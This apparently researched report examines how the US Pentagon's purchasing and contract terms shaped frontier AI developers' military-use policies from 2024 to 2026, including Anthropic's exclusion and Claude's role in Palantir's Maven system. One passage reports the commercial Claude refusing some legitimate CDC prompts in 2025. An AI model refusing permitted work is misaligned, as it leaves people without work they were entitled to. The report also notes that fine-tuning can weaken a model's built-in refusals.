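# Military contracts as leverage over frontier AI developers since 2024

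## How the US military buys AI models, and what leverage a customer has

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Their models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, write text and computer code, analyze documents and images, and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since 2024 the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies have become regular customers for them. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. "The Pentagon" covers both names here.)

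The US military is an unusual customer because it belongs to the same government that could regulate the developers, and because it wants some uses, in weapons and surveillance, that developers have banned. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two such uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the government shut the company out. Whether buying power gives the government real control over these companies depends a good deal on details such as who signs the contract and how much money it actually commits.

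### Who buys, and by what route

The Pentagon's most visible buyer is its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed up the department's use of AI. In July 2025 it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The military services and commands also buy for themselves. *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* (Poulson) reports that the command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, signed a $3.5 million contract with OpenAI for "AI platform training". Intelligence agencies are also customers, both inside the Pentagon (the National Security Agency) and outside it (the CIA). The General Services Administration negotiates government-wide deals for civilian agencies.

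A model can reach these users by three routes. The developer may contract with the agency directly, as in the CDAO awards. It may supply the model to a prime contractor, which holds the government contract and brings in other suppliers under it. According to Lawfare, Claude reached classified networks this way, through the data-analysis company Palantir. Or the agency may get the model from a cloud provider, which rents out computing power and offers other companies' models on government-approved servers. The routes overlap because a prime contractor's software often runs on a cloud provider's servers.

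The purchasing route determines who agrees to the developer's rules. For Claude, the Pentagon's platform partners, not the Pentagon itself, agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling on Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion. The policy therefore bound the military only indirectly. Buying through partners also means that a government that wants to remove a developer has to intervene in other companies' contracts.

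### What can limit a model once the military has it

Three things can restrict how a model is used. Training can give the model built-in refusals, meaning that it tends to decline certain requests no matter who makes them. Monitoring software can flag or block traffic that looks harmful. The usage policy, which is the developer's contractual rules for customers, can forbid a use even if the model would perform it.

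On an ordinary commercial service the developer runs all of this itself, but on a government network it keeps very little of that control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the arrangement for Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national-security users. The only monitoring is a tool that records a risk score for each prompt. The tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so a breach could go on for years without the company hearing of it.

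Anthropic's remaining control is through training. It decides how the model behaves up to delivery, but after that nobody at the company can alter the model or switch it off. A deployed model doesn't take updates as conventional software does, so changing its behavior means training a new model and replacing the old one. Refusals built into the model therefore work without anyone enforcing them, which can hinder a customer with a legitimate purpose. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. The buyer also has a check on training, because cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone uses it operationally, and the Pentagon can ask for changes.

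Most of this account rests on declarations by Anthropic, which was defending itself against the charge that it might sabotage its own product and had a strong incentive to stress how little it controls. But the government offered no evidence against this account and backed away from the claim of a backdoor. The findings are good evidence about Claude Gov but weaker evidence about other developers' models, which may be hosted differently.

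If the findings are right, the 2026 dispute was over contract terms that the developer could not police. The usage policy would then restrain the military only as far as the military chooses to keep its agreements, and the serious bargaining would happen before the contract is signed. The terms still have some value, because government lawyers read contracts and an officer who knows that a use would breach one has a reason to hesitate.

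### Flexible agreements and large headline sums

The form of contract leaves plenty of room for that bargaining. Much of the Pentagon's early business with frontier developers has used the other transaction agreement, a flexible arrangement often meant for prototypes. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) describes such agreements as generally exempt from federal procurement laws and regulations. Ordinary contracts come with standard terms, but in these agreements contracting officials write whatever terms they think necessary to protect the government's interests, as GAO, the auditing office of Congress, explained in September 2025. This flexibility may attract companies that would never accept normal defense contracting. GAO sees weaker oversight as the drawback, for instance of what contractors' work really costs.

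A developer with a usage policy can use this freedom to write its restrictions into the deal, but the Pentagon can just as easily ask it to take them out. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon may award a larger production agreement or a standard contract, so a company that hopes for that work has some reason to be agreeable during the prototype.

The difference in size is easy to overstate because news reports usually give the contract ceiling, the most that the government may spend under an agreement. The "obligated" amount, which the government has legally committed to spend, can be tiny by comparison. OpenAI's agreement of June 2025 had a value of $200 million, but the Pentagon's announcement, reproduced by the contract database HigherGov, put the amount obligated at signature at $1,999,998, or about 1% of that. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted the deal with the department's other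 big technology contracts, which spread huge totals over many years and guarantee only a small part. OpenAI's work was indeed scheduled to finish in about a year, but little of the total was guaranteed at signature. By Poulson's comparison, the little-noticed Cyber Command contract was worth roughly 75% more than the amount first obligated under OpenAI's agreement.

The same gap between obligated funds and potential contract value has opened across federal AI contracting. Brookings, in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, found that obligated funds grew from $261 million to $675 million between its 2022 and 2024 reviews, while the potential value of awards grew from $355 million to $4.6 billion. Obligated funds therefore fell from about 74% of potential value to about 15%.

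Low commitments probably help the customer, since a buyer that has promised little can walk away at little cost and a supplier that has received little is still hoping for more. They also suggest that a developer which relaxes its rules for a $200 million agreement does so much more for future business, or for standing in Washington, than for immediate revenue.

### Four forms of leverage, and how to tell whether they worked

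Contracting leverage is a customer's power to change a supplier's rules or conduct by granting business, attaching conditions to it or withdrawing it. The Pentagon has four forms of this leverage.

Offering a market is the mildest form of leverage, because the military doesn't order the developer to do anything. But a company that bans military use cannot get the money and prestige that come with military contracts.

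A customer that attaches conditions goes further, because it names the change it wants. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the developer can't limit the government's use of a model beyond what the law already prohibits. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

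Any customer may stop buying from a supplier, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendors. Very few customers can also tell everyone else to stop buying, as Hegseth tried to do in February 2026 when he announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive systems on national-security grounds. NSPM-11 later made exclusion a standing policy. Under it, agencies are to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

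The harshest form of leverage is compelling a company to supply its product. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritize or accept orders needed for national defense. A company under such an order is no longer bargaining with a customer, but the power still counts as leverage because Hegseth used it as a bargaining threat. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, he warned Anthropic that he might either exclude it as a risk or invoke the act to compel its services without the restrictions. As the court observed, the second threat implied that the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with excluding it as a risk.

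None of these moves proves influence, because a government can spend and threaten a great deal without changing what a company does, and companies also change their rules for other reasons. Judging whether the leverage worked requires asking whether the developer's conduct changed, whether it would have changed without the pressure, and whether the change lasted.

It is hard to tell whether military pressure caused a developer to change its rules. Developers want revenue and watch their rivals, and some of their executives sincerely believe that democracies should have the best military AI. A company that loosened its rules before the Pentagon asked may have been courting the customer or may have changed its mind, and the two look much alike from outside. The best evidence comes from cases where a company resisted a specific demand and then gave way, or where similar companies faced different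 pressure. How long a change lasts also matters, because a concession limited to one prototype agreement is much smaller than a new policy for all customers.

### Google and Project Maven

An earlier case went differently. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military work, and Google took part. Many Google employees protested, some resigned, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract.

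Google lost little beyond the renewal. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers and announced an AI contract with Microsoft that October. Google had changed its conduct because its own staff had leverage over it, and the Pentagon could respond only by taking its business elsewhere.

The change did not last either. By July 2025 Google was one of the four companies with a CDAO award, and its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform that the Pentagon opened to its workforce that December. The Maven name also remained in use after the protest, and by 2026 it belonged to the Palantir system through which the military was using frontier models.

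### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already had a rule on lethal autonomous warfare, one of the two uses that Anthropic refused. Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and its January 2023 version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets or require a human to approve each shot, though people often think it does one or the other.

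The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected; DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of "fire and forget" homing munitions. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also pass realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and keep each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't stay within those limits, they must end the engagement or seek the operator's input.

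Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval twice. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must agree before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming materiel and not at people. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Under this wording, a language model that ranks possible targets for an officer to choose from would not by itself trigger the senior review, although it might greatly influence who gets hit.

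Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the directive's key phrase has never been clearly defined. According to Lawfare, some department leaders saw the original review process as a bureaucratic barrier to building any autonomous systems, and the 2023 revision was meant mainly to clear up that confusion. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted in *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

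The legal standing of Directive 3000.09 matters most for the developers. It is department policy rather than law, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected that such a short timetable could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the existing review process into statute and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. According to Liang, the House committee's version left much more to the Pentagon.

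The law of war applies to autonomous weapons regardless of the directive. But the requirements for double approval and testing come from the directive, which is the buyer's own policy. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" gives up its contractual veto, and much of the protection that remains depends on a rule its customer can change.

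## How developers dropped or loosened their bans on military use, 2024 to 2025

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta both banned military use of their models, and Google had promised since 2018 not to build AI for weapons. By February 2025, OpenAI and Google had deleted that language. Meta had kept its ban but exempted the US government and its contractors, and Anthropic had written exceptions for selected agencies.

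All four companies changed their rules before any known Pentagon demand to do so. The period is therefore a fair test of the mildest form of leverage, the chance to sell to the military, although several other events at the time might explain the changes just as well.

### OpenAI, January 2024

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy banned using the service to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion, which OpenAI had not announced. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 10 update only as clearer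 wording with more guidance for particular services.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He declined to say whether the broader ban on harm covered all military use. He later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national-security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Verdict, OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such projects.

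The second reason is much more convincing than the first. The phrase "military and warfare" is not hard to understand, and a company worried only about defensive cybersecurity could have written an exception for it.

OpenAI still prohibited weapons, injury to people, destruction of property and break-ins to computer systems. It also told The Washington Times (2025) in January 2024 that it did not allow communications surveillance. Its ban on weapons development survived the rewrite, although the newspaper later wrote that OpenAI had erased that too. OpenAI gave up the rule that covered other military activity. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as the application did not directly involve developing weapons, narrowly defined. She thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon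 as separate from the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy stressed legal compliance over safety, and much weapons development is lawful.

OpenAI's later policies look stricter but allow exceptions. *Usage policies* (2025), effective that October, banned the development, procurement or use of weapons, "including conventional weapons", and any national-security or intelligence use "without our review and approval". OpenAI could therefore still approve national-security and intelligence uses. The version that took effect in November 2026 lets OpenAI make exceptions to its prohibitions for specific partners.

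In July 2026, OpenAI published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which explains how it would judge such requests. In the accompanying principles, the company refuses to support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". It does not categorically rule out offensive military operations or help with targeting, and it does not require a human decision on every action a system takes. Its position on the use of force comes close to the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI had gone from banning military use to approving it case by case in under three years.

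### Anthropic, June 2024

Anthropic had less to remove, because its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6, had no general ban on military use. The policy barred customers from producing or designing weapons and from tracking people without their consent. It counted "battlefield management applications" as such tracking, along with facial recognition and predictive policing.

The same policy allowed Anthropic to sign contracts that adapted its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, if Anthropic judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Anthropic announced the first such exceptions later that month in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. They allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, for example to fight human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns,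 and warn of military activities early enough for diplomats to prevent them.

Anthropic said it was adapting its service to "the unique needs, missions, and legal authorities of governments". The same announcement put two Claude models on the Amazon marketplace that serves US intelligence agencies. Without exceptions, the general rules against tracking people and collecting private information would have ruled out much of what those agencies do.

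Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design and use, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower levels on its risk scale. Its concessions were narrower than OpenAI's, and it described them more openly. However, outsiders could not read the contracts, so they had to rely on Anthropic's summary.

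The government clause was still in the policy in 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an analysis of the company's terms, notes that the clause makes Anthropic the sole judge of whether a government's safeguards are good enough. The clause was a way to give agencies access in 2024, but in 2026 the Pentagon objected to a private company having such a veto at all.

### Meta, November 2024

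Meta's Llama models differ from the others because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which came with the license, prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta repeated the ban for Llama 3.

On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that US defense and national-security agencies could use Llama anyway. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 companies that would bring the models to government, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Some of the uses he described were mundane, such as Oracle's use of Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could repair planes faster. But Scale AI was adapting the model for directly military work, including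 planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

Clegg argued mainly from competition with China. He thought one set of open models would probably become a global standard, as the Linux operating system had, and that democracies would be better off if it was American. He also wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and in line with international law. He named no specific use that the newly admitted agencies had to avoid.

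Meta never removed its public ban. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* described the decision to allow US military use as an exception to the policy, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for models released in 2025, still prohibited military use in almost the same words as before. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to request permission for prohibited uses, case by case. Despite the ban in the license, cloud companies were expanding the US military branches' access to Llama in highly sensitive networks by September 2025, according to Meta (2025). That month, Meta extended the offer to allied countries in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

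The ban had been hard to enforce. Once someone has downloaded a Llama model, Meta cannot see their prompts or the model's outputs. Three days before Clegg's announcement, Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, described a June paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them linked to the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had used Llama to build a tool with potential military applications, even though the ban applied to them. The ban was more likely to stop American contractors, who have lawyers and care about complying with licenses. This is a decent argument for the exemption, whatever Meta's motives were.

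### Google, February 2025

After the 2018 protests over Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and anything else designed or used mainly to injure people or directly help injure them. It also included surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

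The pledge still allowed military customers. In the same post, Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. *Google revises AI principles* notes that the pledge distinguished the company from Amazon and Microsoft. A May 2024 copy of Google's *AI Principles* still included the list of excluded uses, followed by a warning that it "may evolve".

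On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. *Responsible AI*, the post that introduced the new version, cites a global competition for AI leadership. In it, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should together build AI that "supports national security". They didn't mention that the weapons and surveillance pledges were gone. Senator Markey's office complained about this omission in a letter to the company and called the post's language on responsible development vague.

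Google kept parts of the old list in softer form. It would still weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, and would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights. Its products' terms of use continued to prohibit illegal uses, among other things. But it dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance without replacing them. Google would now weigh the risks and benefits of helping a customer with a lawful weapon, which it would previously have refused to do.

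xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had no comparable pledge to drop. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 told users to obey the law and not to harm people, and it named weapons of mass destruction, but it did not rule out military work in general.

### What the staff could do about it

The changes of 2024 and 2025 did not set off a protest as large as the one over Maven. Thousands of Google employees joined that protest, according to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024).

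The clearest opposition came from staff at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them signed a letter urging Google to end its military contracts, which they thought violated its AI principles. Nine months later Google removed the pledge in those principles that best supported their case. In spring 2025 about 300 DeepMind staff in London sought to join a union, partly because of the pledge's removal. Google did not restore it, and in July accepted its Pentagon award.

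The evidence of staff protest is weaker at OpenAI. Many senior people left in 2024, some citing safety and most giving vague reasons. Lazzaro found no way to tell whether the military work had anything to do with their leaving, so it would be a mistake to count the departures as protests.

The protesters of 2018 also had an easier target, a single contract that was up for renewal. OpenAI later removed its ban without announcing it, and Google mentioned the end of its pledge within a post about a progress report, so employees who objected had to persuade their companies to restore a rule that was already gone.

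### How soon the defense work followed

If the chance to sell to the military caused these changes, we would expect the companies to have relaxed the rules that blocked defense work and to have taken on that work soon after.

| Developer | Change to its rules | First known defense work under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 10, 2024: deleted "military and warfare", kept the weapons ban | Pentagon software projects, including work with DARPA, reported within about a week |
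| Anthropic | June 2024: kept its bans, wrote exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis | Claude offered to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir, late 2024 |
| Meta | November 4, 2024: kept its ban, exempted US agencies and contractors | Contractors' projects already under way at the announcement |
| Google | February 4, 2025: deleted its weapons and surveillance pledges | Pentagon award, July 2025 |

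In the first three cases, the developer changed its rules at about the time it was taking on government users. OpenAI was already working with DARPA when it explained its new policy. By October 2024, Lazzaro reports, it had teamed up with Carahsoft, a company that helps agencies buy technology quickly, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. It had also hired a security chief from Palantir, and that year it recruited Katrina Mulligan, who had worked for the Army and the National Security Council, according to The Washington Times. Anthropic wrote its exceptions for intelligence analysis just as it began offering models to intelligence agencies. Meta announced its new rule and new users together. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes Scale AI's "Defense Llama", which resulted from Meta's change, and the government's plans to use Claude to review documents and find patterns in data.

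Google fits less well. Its old pledge allowed plenty of military business and didn't obviously rule out the general-purpose chatbot that Google gave the Pentagon in December 2025. The company had returned to Pentagon work years before; the letter from Senator Markey's office cites a 2021 *Wired* article about it. So Google dropped more of its pledge than the known later work required. It may have wanted the option of weapons and intelligence work later, or an end to arguments about which work the pledge allowed.

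The military market for generative AI was not enormous. In October 2024 the Pentagon had 83 active contracts for it, each worth between $4 million and $60 million, according to reporting that Lazzaro cites. OpenAI was not among the named contractors, though its work could have been hidden under other companies' contracts. Meta gives Llama away, so direct revenue from the model was irrelevant. If a market attracted Meta, it was probably the larger one in which governments and contractors build on Llama and officials in Washington come to see it as a national asset.

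### Rival explanations

Meta and Google gave competition with China as their reason, and OpenAI had turned to a similar argument by October 2024. The reason may well be sincere, but American companies had competed with Chinese ones for years while their bans were in place, so the rivalry alone doesn't explain why the rules changed when they did. It is also the most respectable reason they could give for a profitable decision. Fortune (2024) suggested another motive for Meta. The company was in a dispute over whether Llama deserved to be called "open source", and Clegg's post used the term 13 times. On this reading, supplying the military helped Meta present its own kind of openness as an American standard that officials should protect. The Reuters report on Chinese researchers gave Meta a further reason to look patriotic that week, but it cannot have been the original cause, because three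 days was too little time to sign up 14 partners.

On October 24, 2024, the Biden White House released a national security memorandum on AI, the first of its kind. According to The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*, it encouraged agencies to adopt AI systems to keep an edge over foreign adversaries, but stressed that they must deploy them safely. In a reply published the same day, OpenAI (2024) welcomed the safeguards and the memorandum's support for more chips, electricity and data centers, all of which developers badly wanted. The company said the framework could lead to more national security work, such as logistics and translation.

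The memorandum did not start the trend. OpenAI had dropped its ban nine months earlier, and Anthropic had made its exceptions four months earlier. Only Meta acted afterwards, 11 days later, and some of its partners were already building on Llama by then. Companies may have known what was coming, as OpenAI's prompt and detailed reply suggests. The memorandum probably made military work more respectable and enlarged the expected market.

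The change of administration explains even less, since three of the four policy changes happened under President Biden. It might explain Google's. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) points out that the change came just weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. A company worried about its standing with a new government would have had good reason to drop a pledge that embarrassed the Pentagon. But Google published the new principles with its yearly report on responsible AI, an ordinary occasion for such a change, so the timing is only suggestive.

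There is better evidence that the companies imitated each other. In October 2024, OpenAI wrote that democracies should lead in AI, "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". The following February, Google wrote that democracies should lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". The resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, though both companies could have drawn on language already common in Washington. Each change also made the next one easier. By the time Google dropped its weapons pledge, its main rivals had all found ways to serve the military, so the pledge set it apart from nearly everyone rather than just from Amazon and Microsoft. Still, imitation is hard to separate from the appeal of the military market, because a company has reason to copy a rival's entry only if it stands to gain.

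The remaining explanation is the companies' own convictions, which account better for the restrictions they kept than for those they dropped. Anthropic lost potential business by limiting use for weapons and cyber operations, and its refusal in 2026 to drop its last two restrictions suggests that it believed in at least some of its limits. OpenAI seems to have been less committed to its original ban. In 2023, The Intercept asked whether the company would enforce it against the Pentagon, and OpenAI would not say. By January 2024, some military personnel already appeared to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

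### Had the government asked?

None of the four changes is known to have been a response to a government demand. When OpenAI deleted its ban, the Pentagon was interested in language models but still cautious about them. The Intercept quotes Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, as saying in November 2023 that most current offerings were not mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles. Her remark doesn't suggest that the department was pressing reluctant developers to supply it. At the time, nobody had threatened to exclude a developer for its usage policy, and the "any lawful use" instruction came two years after OpenAI's change.

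Companies and agencies do talk in private. Anthropic wrote of considering the needs of public servants, and OpenAI almost certainly discussed what its rules allowed when it worked with DARPA. Officials may well have asked for changes in those conversations, but such requests would not have been threats if a company could refuse and lose only the sale, as it could then.

The developers probably took on military work willingly because they expected the Pentagon to become a bigger customer, and China and their rivals' example probably made the decision easier to defend. At this stage, the Pentagon had the leverage of any large buyer. That leverage grew when Anthropic, Meta and eventually OpenAI all settled on public bans with negotiated exceptions, because a government that knows a company's limits are negotiable has reason to keep negotiating.

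## Defense contractors, cloud providers and security approvals as the way in

An AI developer that relaxed its usage policy still needed a way to get its model onto military networks. In 2024 Anthropic had a model that agencies wanted but no accredited classified network to run it on, and companies can wait more than a year for the approvals they need to handle government secrets. Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, already had these approvals, so the quickest way to get the model onto a classified network was to put it inside a system that the Pentagon already trusted.

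The developer reached its military customer sooner by going through a defense contractor or cloud provider, but that company held the contract, ran the software and dealt with the officers who used it.

### What a company needs before it can handle secrets

The Pentagon grants security clearances to companies as well as people. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines a company's ownership, managers and security practices before granting a facility clearance, which lets the company work on classified projects. A company cannot apply on its own, because a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. A newcomer therefore has to find a customer or partner without the clearance that would make it more attractive to them.

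Cloud services need separate approval. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security standards for cloud services across the government, and its High level is for unclassified data whose exposure could do severe damage. The Pentagon adds its own Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified as Secret.

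Level 6 accreditation was hard for AI developers to get. Only a limited number of companies had it, including Palantir, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's Claude AI models now available for US defense agencies*. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) made the broader point that companies that had already mastered the government's complex contracting requirements had a head start in selling it AI.

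### The partnerships of 2024 and 2025

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 inside Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's own data and software. Anthropic supplied the model, AWS provided the cloud service that ran it, and Palantir provided the Level 6 environment. The press release, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), described the work only in general terms, such as processing large amounts of complex data.

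Anthropic's usage policy governed this work, with the exception for foreign intelligence analysis that the company had announced in June. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon platforms also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had announced no exception for cyber operations, so it loosened its restrictions more than its public statements at the time suggested. It is unclear whether it did so before the Pentagon began pressing for "all lawful uses" in fall 2025.

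In December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril, a weapons maker that builds drones, interceptors and the software that connects them, said they would use OpenAI's models to improve defenses against drones. The models would help operators detect and assess incoming aircraft and respond quickly, and Anduril would supply data on drone threats for training. OpenAI presented the work as protecting American personnel. Its usage policy still banned developing or using weapons, and a system that helps shoot down a drone is arguably a weapon, even if nobody is aboard the target. The partnership depended on either a generous reading of the ban or an exception to it, and outsiders cannot tell which because the companies did not publish their contract.

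Meta gave its partners far more control, because they could run Llama without Meta's help. Scale AI made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Llama 3, which means training the finished model further, for military work. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's built-in refusals, so a contractor like Scale has considerable control over what the model will refuse to do. Other partners planned to use Llama for logistics and tracking terrorists' finances, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Meta's license still applied, except for its ban on military use, which Meta had just waived for such work.

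In May 2025 Meta also joined Anduril in a project to build headsets for soldiers. Meta brought its display technology and AI models, and Anduril brought Lattice, software that gathers battlefield data for its users. The companies said that private money would pay for the development, so they were risking building a military product before the Army had agreed to buy it. This shows how strongly the prospect of military sales can influence a company, even without a contract. Here too, the companies did not publish the terms for military use.

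### How Claude Gov reached the military

Anthropic eventually stopped relying on its partners' approvals. It began preparing for government work in 2023 and used direct feedback from national-security agencies to build Claude Gov, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the exclusion. The agencies wanted a model better at handling classified information, working in certain foreign languages and analyzing cybersecurity data. Anthropic also made Claude Gov less likely to refuse requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

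These changes were more fundamental than any contract term because they altered the model's own behavior. As far as anyone has shown, the agencies got them by giving feedback as ordinary customers do, without making threats.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partners' platforms. That June the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorized Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest cloud certifications for unclassified information. Anthropic did not win its first direct agreement with the CDAO until July.

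Through Palantir, agencies could thus get Claude on a classified network about seven months before the government authorized it for sensitive unclassified work, while a developer without a partner would have had to wait those months.

Anthropic trains each version of Claude Gov and hands it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and with what people would say. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Once the testers approve the model, it runs on AWS infrastructure, inside software such as Palantir's, where Anthropic cannot monitor or change it.

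As the contractor, Palantir controls through its software which data Claude can access and which tools it can use. These choices can matter as much as the model's training. A model that can only summarize reports poses different risks from the same model connected to a list of targets.

Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it has to learn from other people, and even asking can cause trouble. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. Michael cited this in March 2026 as one reason to treat Anthropic as a risk. He also wrote that Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted the use.

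The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object. Other developers will probably hesitate to ask contractors how the military uses their models.

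### Claude inside the Maven Smart System

Claude's best-known military use was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, which are separate from Claude, mark possible targets with yellow boxes. An officer can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result on the same system.

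Through AIP, users could ask Claude about all this material in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. Claude could therefore influence an attack without picking the target.

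Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS later estimated about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

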